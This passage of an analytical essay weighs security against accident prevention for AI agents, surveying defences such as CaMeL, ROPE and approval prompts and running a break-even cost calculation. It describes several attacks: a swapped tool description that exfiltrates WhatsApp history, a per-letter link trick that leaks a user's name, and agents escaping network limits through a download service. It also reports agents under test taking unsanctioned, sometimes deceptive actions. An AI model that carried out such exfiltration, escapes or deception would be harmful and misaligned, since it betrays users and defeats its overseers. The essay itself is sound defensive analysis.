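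The analysis shows that the principles can explain these attacks. It is weaker evidence that the principles would have stopped them, because it includes no test of the same products with the limits in place. Ten of the eleven attacks also come from one researcher, Johann Rehberger, whose website appears among the paper's affiliations.

None of the eleven cases is an accident, so the claim that the same limits also catch mistakes depends on other evidence. For example, in simulations of the Replit deletion, separating the tests from the live database prevented the harm.

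### One policy for the email assistant

The owner of the design firm could adopt two rules:

1. The assistant may move messages to a recovery folder, but only the owner can delete them permanently.
2. The assistant may send email to addresses the firm has written to before. Any other address needs the owner's approval.

The mail software enforces both, so the assistant cannot override them. The table shows how they apply to the two original failures and some others.

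| What the assistant tries to do | Cause | Result under the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the contract thread while tidying | Mistake | The thread goes to the recovery folder. |
| Email the payroll file to the stranger | Attack | The software holds the email and asks the owner. |
| Send the quarterly figures to a false address for the accountant | Attack | The software asks, but the owner may approve. |
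| Forward the payroll file to the former accountant because of an old message | Mistake | The email goes out, because the firm has used that address before. |
| Tell a client that last year's prices still apply | Either | The email goes out. |
| Mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of the summary | Either | The software allows it. |

The deletion rule works without anyone having to decide which messages matter, but the retention period must be chosen carefully. Nobody had replied to the contract thread for eight months, so a folder that emptied itself after 30 days might permanently delete the thread before the owner noticed it was gone.

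The sending rule restricts one part of the lethal trifecta, the agent's ability to communicate with outsiders. It would probably have stopped Thursday's leak, since an owner who has asked for a summary has good reason to suspect a request to send out the payroll file. The false accountant's address is more dangerous because the owner did ask for an email to the accountant. The owner would miss the problem if the request displayed only "Send figures to accountant?" but might notice it if the request added "new address, first seen in a message from an unknown sender".

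*ROPE* (Ma, Xiao et al., 2026) automates that kind of check. Before the task begins, a model given only trusted information, chiefly the user's request, specifies which sources may supply each sensitive detail, such as a recipient. Ordinary software then checks the agent's proposed action against those sources. An address might have to appear in the request, in a message from an authenticated sender the user named, or in the user's records. An address that came only from a stranger would fail the check.

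ROPE's default for irreversible actions is to refuse unless the request names the target. If that default covered permanently deleting email, "tidy the inbox" would not authorise any deletions, so the agent would keep the contract thread but also all the junk.

Neither policy can catch the wrong answer about prices. ROPE leaves the wording of an email unchecked when the user has asked the agent to write it, because rules about addresses and actions can't be used to check whether a sentence is true. The owner could approve every reply, but would then be doing much of the assistant's work.

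### CaMeL and the cost of a fixed plan

CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, builds limits into the way an agent plans. Willison (2025) explains the design, which develops his own earlier idea, in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. One model, the planner, sees only the user's request and turns it into a short program. Another model reads emails and other untrusted content but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program and tracks where each value came from.

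For Thursday's request, the program would fetch the unread mail, have the reading model summarise it, and show the owner the result. The stranger's paragraph might spoil the summary, but it could not add a step that opened the payroll file, because the planner would have finished the program before either model read the email.

Some programs need to send things. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The reading model has to find the address, and someone who tampered with the notes could supply a false one. Because the software has recorded that the address came from the notes, it lets the program send the document only to a trusted recipient and otherwise requires it to ask the user.

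The fixed plan protects only against attacks. On Monday the planner would have worked from a genuine request and could easily have written a program that deleted every old message, including the contract thread. Saving the thread would still have required a rule about deletion.

A fixed plan can severely limit what an agent can do. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen et al., 2026) tested CaMeL with four models on 60 tasks involving shopping, software projects and everyday errands. Every task required the agent to change its plan after reading something, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first. No attack succeeded, but CaMeL completed none of the tasks. Without a defence, three of the models completed between 52% and 60%, and the fourth completed 10%.

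CaMeL may still be useful for ordinary work, even though it scored zero on tasks designed to require replanning. Only 6 of the 97 tasks in AgentDojo, an older set of tests, need a changed plan. *AutoDojo* found CaMeL the most effective defence overall on those tests, although with four of the five models it reduced the number of completed tasks more than any other defence. Li and colleagues also told their agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, whereas real products often ask.

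A planner can avoid some of this drawback by preparing for more possibilities. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) applied the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner wrote branches in advance for events such as a cookie notice appearing, and its plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of a leading model's performance, but only when a task counted as complete if any of five attempts succeeded. On the same set of 109 tasks, a single attempt succeeded 28% of the time. An attacker could still mislead the agent into taking the wrong branch.

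ROPE uses no fixed plan, and it did much better on the tasks that CaMeL failed. Agents kept up to 84% of the task completions they had managed without a defence, while attacks succeeded at most 0.3% of the time. This suggests that many of CaMeL's failures come from its fixed plan rather than from enforcing limits outside the model. Others need to confirm the result, because Ma and colleagues tested their own defence, and their adaptive attacks came from a tool that most of them had built. They also assumed that none of the agent's tools was malicious.

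### Someone has to write the rules

Software can't enforce the rule "never delete anything important" until someone defines "important", although the rule is closer to what the owner wants than a recovery folder is. The owner did not think of contracts when asking for a tidy inbox, and might not think of them when writing a policy either.

This is the old problem of telling a machine what we want, except that we now have to do it in rules instead of in a request. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats it as unsolved. Reliable enforcement needs a precise rule about a known set of actions, but people write instructions like "do not share sensitive data", whose meaning depends on the situation. A language model can translate such instructions into precise rules, but there is no guarantee that the translation is right. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*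 (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) cites a system whose model-written rules captured only about 71% of the necessary constraints.

The right rules can also change during a task. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a plan, which describes how the agent could do the job, from a policy, which describes what it may do. Someone who asks an agent to find a fault in a program can't say beforehand which files it will need to open, so both the plan and the policy may need updating. But if what the agent reads can change its policy, an attacker can change the policy by planting text for the agent to read.

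Xiang and colleagues would let a model judge proposed changes, provided it sees only short, structured descriptions of them and never the raw emails or web pages. This leaves an attacker far fewer ways to influence the model, though it can still misjudge a change. They also accept that only the user can settle some questions. For example, "Summarise my urgent emails" depends on what the user considers urgent, and even a perfect model can't determine that from the request alone.

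### Approval requests and tired users

Most products deal with this uncertainty by involving the user. Wang, Li and Tian studied 59 research papers, 21 agent products and 26 security add-ons, as of April 2026. Sixteen of the products let users set boundaries, such as which folders an agent may use. Fifteen ask for approval of individual actions, and fourteen let users write rules. Eight of the papers study asking users to label data by how much to trust it, and five study having a model check each action against the user's request, but none of the products does either.

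Wang, Li and Tian conclude that people are essential to agent security because only users know what they want. The adoption figures are weaker evidence for this than the argument about missing information. Companies may prefer approval requests because they are easy to build or shift responsibility to the customer, and public documentation may not reveal every check inside a product. The contrast may also be fading. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, revised later in the year, describes Claude Code as combining a model's assessment of actions with permission rules and optional isolation from the rest of the computer.

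The study also criticises the controls companies have adopted. Asking Claude Code to reorganise a program's login system can produce dozens of approval requests, and people who face that many tend to stop reading them. Some choose "always allow", which widens the agent's permissions for later tasks. Only two of the products offered any way to narrow them again. Rules in plain English are less tiring, but in products such as Claude Code and Cursor the model interprets them itself, which Wang, Li and Tian compare to asking the agent to promise to behave.

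Approval requests are most useful when they are rare. If the design firm's assistant asked before moving each of 400 old messages, the owner would probably approve them all, including the contract thread. The recovery folder makes those requests unnecessary. If the firm sends 40 emails a day and two go to new addresses, the sending rule interrupts the owner twice a day instead of 40 times, so the owner is more likely to notice the payroll file.

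Software can also ask the user to approve only the riskier actions. Wang, Li and Tian report that RTBAS, an experimental system that does this, prevented every targeted attack in controlled tests and reduced the agent's usefulness by 2%. None of the 21 products had adopted the method.

### Could better models make these limits unnecessary?

Some models now resist hijacking well enough that limits outside the model may seem not worth their drawbacks. Li and colleagues tested Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore planted instructions. It completed 55% of the tasks, about as many as an undefended GPT-4o, and attacks against it succeeded about 9% of the time. Li and colleagues suggest that such training may be more practical than the other defences they tried.

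*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that a model has to infer from ambiguous language what the user has authorised, whereas a rule states it. This is only partly convincing, because whoever writes the rule has to resolve the same ambiguity. The paper's argument from consistency is better. A model may refuse an action but take it when an attacker changes the wording, while a working reference monitor applies the same rule every time. An attack that succeeds 9% of the time is a serious threat to a payroll file if the attacker can send many emails.

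According to the paper, better models and outside limits can be used together. Better models attempt fewer forbidden actions, so they also generate fewer approval requests. They are also the main protection against harm from actions the rules permit, such as the wrong answer about prices.

### Could capable models defeat the limits?

More capable models may also be better at getting around their restrictions. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped their own network restrictions through a shared service for downloading software. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* attributes this escape to poor implementation. OpenAI had restricted the agents' direct connections, but the service could still make outside requests for them, so the restrictions did not cover every route out. On this view, the escape does not show that containment is impossible, only that engineers must cover indirect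 routes too.

That is a fair reading of the incident, but anyone could describe almost any escape this way afterwards. Limits that capable models had seriously tried and failed to get past would be more persuasive. The paper concedes that complete enforcement is hard to build, especially when it depends on large, general-purpose services. The software around a model can also have ordinary flaws. Pirch and colleagues report that OpenClaw accumulated more than 100 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities within months of its release in November 2025.

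If engineers remove a permission and the enforcement works, the agent can do strictly less than before, whereas retraining a model to fix one fault may introduce another. Engineers can also inspect explicit limits for gaps before an attacker or a capable model finds them.

The difficulty depends on how much the agent needs to reach. A research cluster contains many services, and each is a possible way out. The design firm's assistant could work through a small mail gateway that lets it only read messages, move them, and send mail to approved addresses. Even a very capable model would have little to exploit there, although it might still persuade the owner to approve something harmful.

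## The argument for putting security first, premise by premise

The owner of the design firm could spend a day setting up a mail gateway that stops the assistant from writing to strangers, or spend it setting up a recovery folder for deleted messages. Someone who would start with the gateway can argue from five premises:

1. Deployed agents read untrusted content.
2. They hold authority worth stealing, such as access to private files or permission to spend money.
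3. Adversaries look for the worst failure and repeat it against every copy of the agent.
4. Training alone cannot guarantee that a model will resist them.
5. Effective controls exist, and organisations underuse them.

The conclusion is that the next unit of effort on agents already in use, such as an engineer's day or a thousand dollars, should go to security. It covers only that next unit, so someone who accepts it could still spend most of a year's budget on preventing mistakes.

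Simon Willison comes closest to defending the whole argument. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), he names accidental damage and prompt injection as the two problems to solve with coding agents, and calls injection "the one I worry about more". In *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* (2025), Schneier agrees about the danger but not about the controls, saying that nobody knows how to defend against these attacks and that people should "stop and really think before deploying any AI agents". That is closer to an argument for waiting to deploy agents than for spending the next day on security.

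Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) supports most of the premises but does not rank attacks above accidents. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, explains why a complete fix for prompt injection is unlikely and what to do instead.

### Untrusted content and valuable permissions

An agent has to read other people's text to be useful. *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, an essay by Schneier and Barath Raghavan on Schneier on Security, points out that access to the whole web makes an agent valuable and also lets attackers reach it.

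Even an agent that reads only the firm's files can receive untrusted text through the descriptions of its tools. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a 2025 demonstration in which the security company Invariant Labs built a tool that supplied a random fact each day. The user ran it alongside a genuine WhatsApp tool. The researchers' tool later switched to a new description containing instructions on how to use WhatsApp, and the agent sent the user's message history to a number the researchers controlled. The user had approved the WhatsApp tool and had no reason to suspect the other one.

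The evidence that agents hold too much authority comes partly from governments. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written jointly with cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, warns that organisations often grant permissions too broadly. Its examples include a calendar assistant that can see everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. In a longer hypothetical case, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its finance system, email and contracts. An attacker who compromises one minor tool can then change contracts and approve payments, and the records look normal because the agent did everything under its own name.

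The same guidance recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. An agent restricted in this way has access to little worth stealing, so the argument applies only weakly to it. Broad permissions also make accidents worse, as PocketOS found when its coding agent used an overly permissive token to delete the company's bookings. The second premise is therefore a good reason to reduce permissions, but it doesn't show that attackers are the bigger problem.

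### Failures that attackers can repeat

Customers of the same product often use the same model and surrounding software, so a text that hijacks one copy may hijack many. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Miessler imagines an attacker who spends months collecting email addresses and other ways to reach people's agents. The attacker waits until enough people have AI reading their messages, then releases an attack that spreads from one agent to another.

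Accidents can repeat too. When Wang and colleagues recreated the deletion of photos stored in iCloud, two coding products lost the files in every attempt. But a customer encounters that hazard only by chance, whereas an attacker can deliver a malicious text to everyone on a list.

Having many identical copies also helps the defender, since a vendor who learns of an attack can often fix them all at once. In June 2025 Willison listed more than a dozen attacks on well-known products and noted that the vendors had promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data got out. No vendor can do this for a customer who has combined tools from several companies, because the dangerous combination may exist only on that customer's computer.

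A stronger objection is that the large losses have not yet happened. In September 2025 Willison told The Economist that nobody had yet stolen millions of dollars this way. Willison later predicted that in 2026 coding agents would have a security disaster comparable to the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, and in August still hoped to be wrong. If 2026 ends without such a disaster, that will be modest evidence that attackers find agents harder to profit from than Willison expected.

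David C answers with the history of SQL injection, a similar attack on databases. Researchers first described it in the 1990s, and attacks peaked around 2010, when databases were a core part of many websites and few of those sites were protected. It took a decade of breaches to produce better defaults. David C fears the same pattern with prompt injection, because companies are now adding language models to most of their software. One precedent can't show that the pattern will recur, but it shows that a low number of early attacks can be misleading.

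### Training without a guarantee

David C argues that training shouldn't be relied on because a language model only predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word), so it has no built-in boundary between instructions and data.

Anthropic has recently published evidence on the other side. Claude Code's *auto mode* assesses the agent's actions automatically so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. Willison reports that Anthropic hired Trajectory Labs to attack auto mode in 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen, and that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models.

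This is a good result, but the true success rate could still be high enough to matter. If the 720 attempts were independent, an attack with a true success rate of 0.4% would fail every time in about 6% of such tests (0.996⁷²⁰ ≈ 0.06). The attempts were probably not independent, because each scenario ran ten times. If all ten runs of a scenario always came out the same way, the test would have only 72 independent results, and an attack with a true success rate of 4% would fail every time in about 5% of such tests.

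Real attackers can also use attacks that the test didn't include. On 26 August, less than two weeks after auto mode started to become the default, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published a working attack on it. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, explains that Rehberger got the agent to download an archive and run code that looked harmless but loaded a malicious file. Crosley, in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, reports that the main attack succeeded in three of five runs, and that two versions of another attack succeeded in three and four of five. Rehberger warned that such small samples don't establish a general success rate. They do show that attacks on auto mode can succeed, even though the test recorded zero successes in 720.

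Training can't guarantee that an agent will never make mistakes, either. Attacks are different because people exploit whatever weakness remains. Willison calls 99% "a failing grade" in application security, since an attacker will look for the other 1%, whereas a firm that prevented 99% of its accidents would have done very well. Willison's standard is about right for a secret whose theft would ruin the firm, but it is too strict for comparing costs, because a defence that stops 99% of attempts still prevents most of the loss if attackers make few attempts.

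#### Does resisting manipulation depend on alignment?

Some people may object that the argument separates security from alignment when the two belong together. An assistant that recognises a stranger's instruction and sticks to what its owner wants is doing what alignment researchers hope for. OpenAI's training of GPT-5.6 against an attacking model could count as security work or alignment work. If better alignment makes agents harder to hijack, putting security first might mean funding alignment.

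The agencies' guidance also supports this point about developers' budgets. In one of its examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible switches off security updates because they require restarts. The agent misreads its goal and so creates an opening for attackers, which a filter for malicious text would not prevent.

But alignment is not enough. Schneier and Raghavan argue that an agent can interpret its inputs accurately and still act wrongly if an attacker supplied them, as with the false address for the accountant. The objection also matters little to the firm's owner, who can't retrain the model and can only choose limits on its actions.

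### Controls that exist but go unused

Schneier and David C may be answering different questions when they appear to disagree about whether anyone can defend an agent. Nobody has shown how to build an agent that reads anything, does anything and always resists attackers, but people do know how to limit the damage by removing some of the agent's abilities. David C recommends that when a model reads text from someone, its permissions drop to what that person would have. This rule came out of an online discussion involving Willison. A stranger who emails the design firm can't open the payroll folder, so the assistant shouldn't be able to open it while reading the stranger's email. If the remaining risk is too high, David C says, the job may be unsuitable for a language model.

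OpenAI's Lockdown Mode is a control of this kind that ordinary customers can turn on. Since June 2026 it has restricted the outgoing connections that ChatGPT could use to send data to an attacker. Willison likes it because fixed rules enforce it and no AI system has to judge whether a request is suspicious. Because it is optional, it also supports the claim that people underuse such controls. But OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said it was meant for people at higher risk and made the product less useful. Many customers may have good reason to leave it off, so low use doesn't by itself show neglect.

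Fixed rules can have gaps. Anthropic allowed Claude's web tool to open only addresses the user had typed, search results, and links on pages it had already opened. In July 2026 Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited those links. Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter of the alphabet and persuaded Claude to spell out the user's name by following them. The site's records then contained the user's name, city and employer. Anthropic closed the gap by no longer letting the tool follow links on pages it opened. This fix blocks every attack that depends on such links, however the attacker words the request, which retraining the model could not guarantee.

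Asking a person to approve each action is the most familiar control, but it may be among the weakest. In a study for Anthropic, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, and partway through each session the researchers swapped the command in one approval request for a clearly dangerous one. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked 89% of the dangerous actions. The command was equally dangerous whether it came from an attacker or a mistake, so the study is evidence against relying on approvals to stop either.

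The NCSC's recent advice likewise presents its controls as ways to limit both unintended and malicious activity. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the agency published the advice in August 2026 after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had asked for. The advice recommends isolating higher-risk agents, blocking network connections unless the task needs them, using short-lived passwords and tokens, and being able to stop an agent at once. The fifth premise is therefore strongest for controls that also prevent accidents, where there is the least reason to choose between security and safety.

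### A break-even calculation

Even if all five premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow, because they establish only that attacks are dangerous and that defences help. They leave out how much harm accidents do and how hard accidents are to prevent. Incident catalogues suggest that accidents have so far caused more real incidents than prompt injection has, so a comparison of the two could easily favour safety.

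Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's agents do a million tasks and that one in 10,000 goes wrong without an attacker, at an average cost of $200. The company then has 100 accidents and loses $20,000. Suppose also that 2% of injection attempts succeed and that each success costs $5,000.

An attempt then costs the company 0.02 × $5,000 = $100 on average. Attacks cost as much as accidents once there are 200 attempts, because 200 × $100 = $20,000. That is one attempt in every 5,000 tasks, and only four of the 200 succeed. In general, the break-even point is

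> *e* = (*p* × *C*) ÷ (*s* × *D*)

where *e* is the share of tasks that meet an attempt, *p* is the chance of an accident in one task, and *C* is the average cost of an accident. *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, and *D* is the average cost of a success. Here *e* = (0.0001 × 200) ÷ (0.02 × 5,000) = 0.0002.

The table shows how far the break-even point moves when one input changes and the others stay the same.

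| Change | Attacks cost as much as accidents when attempts reach |
|---|---|
| No change | 1 task in 5,000 |
| Accidents are ten times as common, or cost $2,000 each | 1 task in 500 |
| Accidents are a tenth as common, or cost $20 each | 1 task in 50,000 |
| 0.2% of attempts succeed, or each success costs $500 | 1 task in 500 |
| 20% of attempts succeed, or each success costs $50,000 | 1 task in 50,000 |

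Published figures can replace some of the invented ones, though none fits exactly. In Tang and colleagues' logs of coding sessions, damage that was hard to reverse occurred about once in every 1,900 sessions. If we use that as the accident rate and keep the cost at $200 per accident, the break-even point moves to one task in 950. Damage that is hard to reverse may well cost more than $200, which would favour safety further.

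The success rate of attacks depends heavily on what the agent does. manveerc's *The Prompt Injection Problem* cites Anthropic's February 2026 results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with all safeguards on. When the model operated a computer through its screen, automated attacks succeeded 8% of the time on the first try and about half the time with unlimited tries. In coding tasks they never succeeded. At an 8% success rate, attacks would overtake accidents at one attempt per 20,000 tasks. If the rate in coding were zero, attacks would never overtake accidents there. A company could therefore reasonably put security first for its computer-use agent and safety first for its coding agent, even if both used the same model. The later attacks on coding agents suggest, however, that a zero rate may not last.

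The number of attempts is the hardest input to find. According to SmarterArticles, Check Point's detections of indirect prompt injection approached 1% of all the prompts it observed by May 2026. If 1% of tasks met an attempt, the rate would be 50 times the break-even rate in the example, and attacks would cost as much as accidents even if only one attempt in 2,500 succeeded. But the 1% figure needs the same caution as Check Point's other counts, and it covers prompts rather than tasks. It makes it harder to assume that attempts are rare, but the design firm can't use it to predict how many to expect.

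#### Why the attack rate can rise

Unlike accidents, attacks become more frequent when they are profitable. Suppose each successful attack costs the company $5,000, of which the attacker gains $1,000 and the rest is repairs and lost business. At a 2% success rate, an average attempt earns the attacker $20. If making the attempt and collecting the money costs less than that, the attacker has a reason to try more often and other criminals have a reason to join in. If attempts rose tenfold, from one task in 5,000 to one in 500, the company's loss from attacks would rise from $20,000 to $200,000.

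Nobody profits when an agent deletes a contract thread by mistake, so the accident doesn't encourage anyone to cause another. Accidents can still become more common if owners give their agents harder tasks or broader permissions. But owners can reverse those changes, whereas they may learn of an attacker's decision only after the loss.

The same incentives can also drive attackers away, since those who only want money stop once attempts no longer pay, as Herley's condition implies. But waiting for losses from attacks to exceed losses from accidents before acting is a poor rule. Suppose a company meets one attempt in 25,000 tasks and loses $4,000 to attacks and $20,000 to accidents. If attempts then rose fivefold, as Check Point's detections did between March and May, the two losses would be equal within about three months. A company that started work on its controls only then might lose far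 more before it finished.

### Choosing the next day's work

Total losses still don't decide where the next day should go, because some losses are easier to prevent than others. Suppose attacks and accidents each cost the company $20,000 a year, and an engineer has three possible jobs, each taking a day:

- Restricting outgoing mail would halve the loss from attacks and save $10,000.
- Adding a recovery folder would prevent 80% of the loss from accidents and save $16,000.
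- Removing permissions that the agent doesn't need would cut both losses by 45% and save $18,000.

The engineer should remove the permissions first. That leaves $11,000 in losses from attacks and $11,000 from accidents. If the other jobs still work as well as before, the recovery folder would save $8,800 and the mail restriction $5,500, so the folder comes next. The mail restriction, which is the narrower security measure, comes last even though attacks and accidents cost the same here. It would move up if the recovery folder were less effective or the attack rate were rising.

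The most serious weakness in the argument as stated is that its conclusion is about where to spend the next unit of effort, while its premises are mostly about how bad attacks can be. Its defenders need the further premise that the next day spent on security prevents more loss than the next day spent on anything else. That is plausible for an agent with broad permissions and no enforced limits. It becomes less plausible as the owner adds controls, because owners usually add the easiest and most effective ones first.

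### Wrong goals and agents still in testing

Security controls can enforce a decision about what an agent may do, but they can't establish whether the decision was right. The agent that switches off updates to avoid restarts might have permission for every step. As an owner gets better at keeping out attackers, a larger share of the remaining losses will come from agents doing permitted things for the wrong reasons.

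Defenders of the argument can accept this objection. They claim that security should get the next unit of effort, but someone must still work out what the agent should be doing. The objection does rule out a stronger claim that people sometimes slide into, that a secure agent needs no further work.

The words "already in use" also leave out agents in training and testing. The break-in at Hugging Face came from an internal test, and the British AI Security Institute's own tests led agents to take unsanctioned actions against real people. UK Defence Journal's *UK cyber agency warns over frontier AI behaviour* reports that Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, responded in August to incidents in which models being evaluated had taken such actions on the open internet, sometimes deceptively. No customer had deployed those agents, and no outside attacker had hijacked them.

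The design firm's owner can reasonably ignore agents in testing because the owner doesn't have any. A developer can't, because its engineers divide their time between products and internal tests, and a policy of first protecting deployed agents from strangers could leave the tests poorly isolated. Many of the same controls would help with both, but someone has to decide to install them in both places.

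### Urgency and importance

A problem is urgent if delay will soon do harm, and important if a great deal is at stake overall. A house's leaking tap is more urgent than its weak foundations, but less important. The Information's *Same Flaw Found in Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and GitHub Copilot* similarly contrasts the AI industry's worries about possible threats to humanity with flaws in coding agents that endanger businesses now.

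The most important risk may well be a misaligned system far more capable than today's agents. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk from superintelligent AI very small will require slowing development for many years, because nobody is within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align such a system. Lifland writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI research and development paused as soon as possible. The piece doesn't discuss email assistants, but anyone who accepts its view has a strong reason to oppose moving alignment researchers to work on prompt injection.

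The claim that security is urgent while alignment is important is too simple, because urgency depends on how long the work takes as well as on when the harm will arrive. Near-term harm is therefore a poor guide to what society should fund first. An owner can restrict an assistant's outgoing mail in an afternoon. But if alignment takes ten years and dangerous systems arrive in five, alignment research is already late, even though no customer has yet lost anything for lack of it.

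The conclusion does hold in a narrower set of cases. If a deployed agent reads text from strangers, can reach something valuable and has no enforced limits on what it can send, spend or delete, the person running it should add those limits next. They are usually quick to install, attacks can become more frequent before anyone notices, and stolen data can't be recovered. Some of the limits, such as a delay before permanent deletion, also prevent accidents. Once they are in place, further work should go wherever it prevents the most loss, which will often mean preventing accidents.

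This version depends on who is choosing. The design firm's owner can't do alignment research, so an hour spent on the assistant's permissions takes no time away from that research. A developer, a government or a charity can fund either security work or alignment research, and the state of today's email assistants is only a small part of their decision.

### How Anthropic divided its effort

Anthropic faced a choice of that kind in late 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), discusses misuse and loss of control together in the opening of *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that Lifland criticises. Whether someone can use a model to carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon depends on its developer's safeguards and tests. Loss of control depends on how carefully the developer trains the model, how well anyone can see what is happening inside it, and whether the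 developer will hold it back if something looks wrong.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from a very large body of text. Amodei's two main reasons are to improve the security around the model's weights and the quality of its alignment. The delay was not a response to an incident.

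*Weights* are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them has the model. "Security" in this passage therefore means preventing theft, not stopping a stranger's email from hijacking an assistant, so the delay is not evidence that Anthropic puts deployed agents first. Anthropic treated both security and alignment as conditions for starting work on a more powerful model, so the delay is not evidence that it puts security ahead of alignment either. Neither can replace the other, because a well-aligned model can still be stolen and guarding the weights does not correct a model's wrong goals.

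The passage doesn't say how much money or staff time went to each reason. In a comment on StanislavKrym's post, Roger Dearnaley notes that the essay also describes moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities work to alignment and safety. On that account, some of the extra effort came from capabilities work rather than from security or safety. A developer that can slow its capabilities work has more to spend on both security and alignment, but the owner of a single email assistant doesn't have that option.
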